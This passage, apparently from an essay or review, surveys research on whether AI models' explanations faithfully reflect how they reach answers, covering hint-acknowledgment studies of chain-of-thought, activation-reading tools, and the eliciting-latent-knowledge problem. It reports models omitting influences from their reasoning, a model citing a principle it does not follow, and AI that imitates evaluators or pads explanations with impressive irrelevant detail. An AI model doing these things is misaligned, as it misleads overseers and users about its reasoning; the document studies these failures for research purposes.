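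Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did this for 18 language models. Each model answered a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. A second model, acting as the reader, then predicted how the first would answer about a patient who differed in at most two respects. It made one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

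gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 percent, 9 of the 30 percentage points of error are gone, which is a gain of 30 percent. The 18 models' gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent. Explanations that other models wrote for the same answers helped less, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model has some information about its own behaviour that other models lack.

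Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one case GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the experimenters swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

The gain also depends on the reader and the questions. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that explanations raised a weaker AI reader's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15, because the stronger reader could already predict more without them. Human readers improved too. The gain changed with how Hong and Roth constructed the follow-up questions, so a single figure for how faithful a model's explanations are means little without a description of the questions used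 to measure it.

### Why 92 out of 100 can mean little

Suppose a team writes 100 altered descriptions of drugs and asks the AI whether each drug will lower ERK activity. The AI's explanation implies that the answer depends on whether the drug blocks MEK. The AI's predictions match the explanation in 92 cases, which looks like strong evidence that the explanation is faithful.

The rival explanation is that the AI bases its predictions on the drug's name. In 80 of the descriptions, the name and the target lead to the same prediction, so a match there doesn't favour either explanation. In the other 20, the team changed the name so that it no longer indicates the target, for instance by giving a MEK blocker an invented name or by putting "-metinib" on a drug that blocks something unrelated. The AI's predictions match its explanation in only 12 of those 20.

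Since only two answers are possible, the rival matches in the other 8, for a total of 88 out of 100. Tossing a coin for each of the 20 would produce 12 or more matches about a quarter of the time. A faithful explanation should match nearly all 20, so 12 is a bad result and suggests that the AI uses a mixture of the name and the target, or something that neither explanation mentions.

The team should therefore report the score on the 20 cases separately and write more cases like them. It should choose the cases before seeing the AI's answers, because otherwise it could pick a rival that made the explanation look good.

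### Changing the cause that the explanation names

If an explanation names a cause, researchers can change that cause in the AI's input and check whether the prediction changes. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this automatically. In one case, a short piece of code picks a random whole number from 2 to 11 when given the inputs 10 and 2, but the language model Gemma 3 often wrote that the range was 2 to 9. The code labels its inputs "max" and "min", and an investigating AI guessed that these labels were misleading the model. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses with the original labels, but in 1 of 30 when they were replaced with the neutral labels "a" and "b".

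Such an edit should affect the prediction only through the cause being tested, as Woodward requires of an intervention. Replacing a real drug's name with an invented one removes the ending "-metinib", but it also prevents the AI from using what it has learned about that drug. A better edit would use the same invented name in both versions and add or remove only the ending.

A prediction that doesn't change is harder to interpret, for the same reason that a zebrafish mutant with no defect is. The AI may use both the name and the target, with either one enough to produce the same answer. To test for this, the team would have to change each one separately and then both together.

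Biologists could run this test on statements from the Scientist AI's Explainer. They would ask for the probability that ERK activity falls, first assuming that the drug blocks MEK and then assuming that it doesn't, with everything else the same. If the statement matters to the prediction, the two probabilities should differ. But the Predictor can also answer without the Explainer, and then the same statements may not affect its answer.

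### How often models state what influenced them

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers test this reasoning by planting a hint in the question. If the answer changes to match the hint, the hint probably influenced it, and faithful reasoning should mention the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions with hints pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to that answer. One AI judge found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of those cases, while a combination of keyword rules and a panel of three other AI judges put the figure at 82.6 percent. By the first judge's count, individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent, and larger models did not reliably acknowledge hints more often. The models acknowledged hints presented as coming from a stolen answer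 key 79.4 percent of the time, but hints presented as the model's own earlier answer only 35.5 percent of the time.

People who see only the final answer learn much less about what influenced it than people who also see the reasoning. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a hint influenced the answer in 10,506 cases. In 55.4 percent of these, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the final answer did not. The reverse happened in 0.5 percent.

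Other measurements give quite different rates. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that models mentioned a planted hint in 20.7 percent of 1,908 trials, although when asked afterwards they confirmed having seen it 99.4 percent of the time. That study counts hints that could have influenced the answer, whether or not they did, so some of the omissions may be harmless. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) found that models mentioned a hint written as an equation far more often than one that just gave the answer.

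How a model receives information also affects how often its reasoning records that information's influence on the answer. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 models clues about a user's opinions. Among answers that followed those opinions, they counted how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the clue came from a tool, such as an email search, than when it was in the user's own message, with gaps of 8 to 77 percentage points. The models also recorded it less often when they had to infer the opinion from raw material.

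An AI that explains biology would get much of its evidence through tools that search papers and databases. These experiments used opinions and test answers, not biological evidence, so the rates may not carry over. The risk is that the AI takes its conclusion from a review article and then writes a mechanism that appears to follow from the raw measurements. A reader would then count the mechanism as independent support for the review.

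A correct answer does not guarantee that the explanation matches how the model reached it. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between how faithful a model's reasoning was and whether its answer was correct.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also look for the cause given in the explanation in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an input. If the explanation is that the drug blocks MEK, something in the activations should differ between drugs that block MEK and drugs that don't.

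Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools for reading a model's activations. One answers questions about them, another describes them in words, and the third breaks them into features with short labels. An AI reader, with or without one of these tools, had to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change the model's behaviour. None of the tools improved the reader's predictions for either of the two models studied, and the result was the same with readers from three companies.

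The tools usually detected both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but they almost never showed the link between the two. For the tool that describes activations in words, an AI judge found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6 percent of the edits that changed the behaviour. Jonas and Kording met the same problem with transistors that tracked a pixel's brightness without controlling it. An AI may likewise represent the fact that a drug blocks MEK but base its prediction on the drug's name.

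Earlier experiments were more encouraging, because the same kinds of tool helped researchers find behaviours deliberately trained into a model. Karvonen and colleagues also allowed their reader only to read the activations, not to change them. A stronger test is to erase the model's representation of "blocks MEK" and see whether the prediction changes. Until the reading tools improve, I would rely mainly on changing the cause, in the input or in the activations, and use readings of activations to suggest which causes to change.

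### Eliciting latent knowledge

Suppose biologists train an AI to report whether the *lac* operon is on in a particular cell. They grade its answers using a green fluorescent protein whose gene switches on together with the operon, and during training the glow always matches the operon's state. The AI could get a perfect score either by reporting whether the operon is on or by reporting what a biologist would conclude from the glow. Suppose a mutation then switches on the fluorescent gene while the operon stays off. The correct answer is "off", but an AI that has learned to imitate the biologist will answer "on".

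Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. "Latent" here means that the person asking can't observe the thing directly. In their example, a camera films a diamond, and a thief steals the diamond but makes the camera keep showing it. They call an AI a direct translator if it reports what is really there, and a human simulator if it reports what a person watching the video would believe.

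In 2022 their organization, the Alignment Research Center, offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describes the main families of proposals and gives a counterexample to each. One idea was to reward answers that vary more, because a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video looks the same. But an AI could vary its answers by picking at random among the situations that fit the video. Another idea used a series of cases in which a thief raises a screen in front of the camera faster each time. The human simulator's answer flips abruptly once the screen moves too fast to see, so training could penalize large changes in the answer when little has changed inside the AI. This fails if the AI stores information in something like sentences, because adding "not" to a sentence is a small change that greatly alters its meaning.

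Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the problem into mathematics. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is what the AI's own model of the world makes most probable. An AI is robustly capable if it continues to earn as much reward as possible however conditions change. They prove that for a sufficiently capable AI with enough information, honest answers and truthful answers are the same, so rewarding the truth would reward honesty. The trouble is that people can only reward what they *judge* to be true. Two results follow:

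- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict, every robustly capable AI will give the answers that the evaluator would accept, and not honest ones.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other conditions, and the training method has no preference among robustly capable AIs, it may produce one that imitates the evaluator.

The second result is the impossibility theorem. An honest AI and an imitator give the same answers throughout training and earn the same reward, so a method that measures only performance provides no basis for choosing the honest one.

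The proofs assume that the AI and the people asking divide the world into the same variables, so that a question about the repressor means the same thing to both. They also assume that the AI isn't mistaken about what it observes, and that each question is about the value of one variable. The theorem therefore covers "Is the repressor on the operator in this cell?" but not questions about causal structure, such as "Does lactose act through the repressor?", which are closer to what a biologist wants from a mechanism. I see no reason to expect these to be easier.

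The theorem is weaker than the paper's title. It shows that such training *may* produce an imitator, but not how likely this is. It also doesn't rule out methods that do favor some capable AIs over others, for example by using information about a model's internal workings. Friedl and colleagues suggest using such information as feedback.

They state that their results apply to systems without goals, such as the Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues say their design reduces the general ELK problem but doesn't fully resolve it. (Francis Rhys Ward is an author of both papers.) Their AI keeps "the operon is on" apart from "a biologist wrote that the operon is on", so a user can ask about the first without getting an answer to the second. The Explainer must state its reasons in the same language, and training penalizes reasons that don't fit together. Bengio and colleagues concede that the network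 could still contain beliefs it can't put into words, but argue that their safety guarantee would still hold, because causing serious harm would take a coordinated pattern of wrong predictions, which they expect training to produce very rarely.

Keeping the two statements apart directly addresses the human simulator if the Predictor interprets the first one correctly. The training data doesn't determine that interpretation for things nobody has observed. Whether the theorem's second result applies depends on whether the training favors one of the two readings. The Scientist AI's preference for short theories might make it do so, since a single fact about the operon can explain what many biologists wrote about it, but this is an unproven hope.

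Biologists do have one practical advantage, because many latent things eventually become observable. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, which astronomers inferred from the orbit of Uranus before anyone saw it through a telescope. The *lac* repressor was also latent until biochemists isolated it in 1966. A laboratory could therefore withhold every result from one kind of measurement during training, ask the AI what that measurement would show, and compare its answers with the withheld results. Accurate answers would be evidence of honesty about latent things in general, though an AI could still imitate people on questions that no instrument can yet settle.

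### Feeling that one understands

In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers and flush toilets. After the participants had to write out, step by step, how some of the devices work, they rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this initial overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth. It was strong for devices and for natural phenomena such as tides, but much weaker for facts, film plots, and procedures such as baking a cake. People are therefore especially likely to overrate their understanding of mechanisms, the form in which biologists want their explanations.

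Deena Weisberg and colleagues found a related weakness in 2008. They gave people good and bad explanations of psychological findings, and added an irrelevant phrase about brain scans to some of them. People without training and students taking a neuroscience course rated the bad explanations as more satisfying when they contained the phrase, but experts did not. Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues replicated the effect in 2015, and found that adding pictures of brains made no further difference. In 2024 Elizabeth Bennett and Peter McLaughlin combined 60 experiments and found a small average effect that varied a lot between studies.

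Emily Hopkins, Weisberg and Jordan Taylor showed in 2016 that, in other sciences as well as neuroscience, people prefer explanations that include irrelevant details from a more fundamental science, such as chemical details in a biological explanation. An AI could exploit this preference even if nobody intended it to. When explaining why the ERK signal fades after an hour, it might mention that MEK attaches phosphates at threonine 202 and tyrosine 204. This is true and makes the account sound more mechanistic, but it doesn't explain why the signal fades.

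Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett argued in *Nature* in 2024 that AI could produce such illusions throughout a scientific community. Scientists may believe they understand a phenomenon because they have a tool that predicts it. They may also believe they are considering every hypothesis when they are considering only those their AI tools can test, or that a tool is neutral when it reflects its builders' views. Messeri and Crockett worry that scientists will then produce more and understand less, and that too many of them will settle on the same few methods. They base their argument on what psychologists and philosophers know about people, not on measurements of AI's effects on science. Their concern about prediction applies less to an AI that writes mechanisms than to a black-box predictor, because a scientist can at least test her own understanding of a mechanism.

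### Experiments with AI explanations

People readily report that an AI's explanation has helped them. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people rated how well they understood and how much they trusted charts meant to show how an AI reached its decisions. Adding explanations written by a language model raised both ratings.

Such ratings may not reflect understanding. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes an experiment by Michael Chromik and colleagues in which people felt they understood a model after reading explanations of it, but did poorly at predicting its decisions in new cases. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) found that explanations written by a language model helped learners no more than working a task out for themselves, even when AI judges had rated the explanations highly. Short explanations by experts did help learners who had started out well. These comparisons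 were exploratory, but they give a reason not to let one AI grade the clarity of another's explanations.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative of these experiments. In it, 200 people predicted how a simulated AI would classify wavy lines on a chart. Highlighting marked the part of the line that the AI supposedly used. Because Baer and colleagues had written the AI's rule, they could make the highlighting exactly 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent correct. Participants practised on 20 charts with feedback and then made 20 predictions without it.

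People predicted less accurately with highlighting that was 70 or 55 percent correct than with fully correct highlighting. The comparison between 85 and 100 percent was inconclusive. Even with fully correct highlighting, only some participants scored well above chance. Participants' ratings of their own understanding tracked their accuracy only when the highlighting was fully correct, so the people who most needed a warning, those with flawed explanations, had the least informative ratings.

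The form of an explanation can also affect understanding. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared two ways of explaining what would have changed an AI's decision. For a drug, one would give a single dose at which the prediction changes, and the other would give a range of doses. Ranges improved understanding compared with no explanation, while single values had no statistically significant effect. But people were no better at imitating the AI afterwards with one form than with the other.

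### Scoring readers on new interventions

Asking readers whether an explanation was clear is easier than testing their understanding, but in these experiments their replies were often misleading. Researchers should therefore ask readers to predict the results of interventions that the explanation doesn't mention. The researchers can then compare these predictions with three different sets of answers.

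| Reader's predictions compared with | What agreement indicates |
|---|---|
| What a program derives from the written mechanism | The reader has understood the explanation |
| What the AI itself predicts | The explanation is faithful |
| What happens in cells | The mechanism is correct |

A reader who understands a false mechanism will do well on the first comparison and badly on the third. If a program can derive the consequences, researchers can also compare its output with the AI's predictions, which tests faithfulness without depending on how well anyone understands the explanation.

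A good way to test whether a reader understands the operon is to ask what happens when the repressor can't bind allolactose. The genes should then stay off even when there is plenty of lactose, so a reader who wrongly believes that lactose attaches directly to the genes will get it wrong. The more obvious questions are weaker. If asked about a cell with a broken permease, the same reader will correctly predict that the genes stay off, because little lactose gets in. Asking what happens with lactose and no glucose is worse still, because it only tests memory.

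A few questions should have no answer in the explanation, such as how many molecules of enzyme the cell will make, so that readers can get credit for recognizing what it leaves open. A comparison group should read an unrelated explanation, because a geneticist could answer many of the questions without reading anything. The test can be short, because someone guessing at random between a rise, a fall and no change would get at least 8 out of 10 questions right only about once in 300 attempts.

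The best argument against this kind of scoring is that people can predict correctly without understanding. Some of Baer and colleagues' participants predicted the AI's decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what it was using. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025) argues that an illusion of understanding includes how people judge their understanding of an explanation as a whole, not just how they misjudge their performance on a specific problem. A biologist who understands the operon can connect it to other things she knows, notice when it doesn't apply, and think of questions nobody has asked her. If scientists write mechanisms to do well on a prediction test, they may produce rules of thumb that give the right answers but explain very little.

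Conversely, someone may follow every arrow in a ring of three repressors and still be unable to say whether it will oscillate, because that takes a calculation. Letting readers use a simulator would fix this, but the test would then measure whether they can set up the simulator correctly.

I think the objection shows that a good score isn't enough, but it doesn't justify using ratings of clarity instead, because they also fail to measure the other parts of understanding. Questions where the likely wrong rules give different answers from the mechanism will catch many readers who have learned a rule of thumb. Asking readers to draw the mechanism and to name a result that would make them reject it will catch more. Some will still pass with a mistaken idea that none of the questions exposed.
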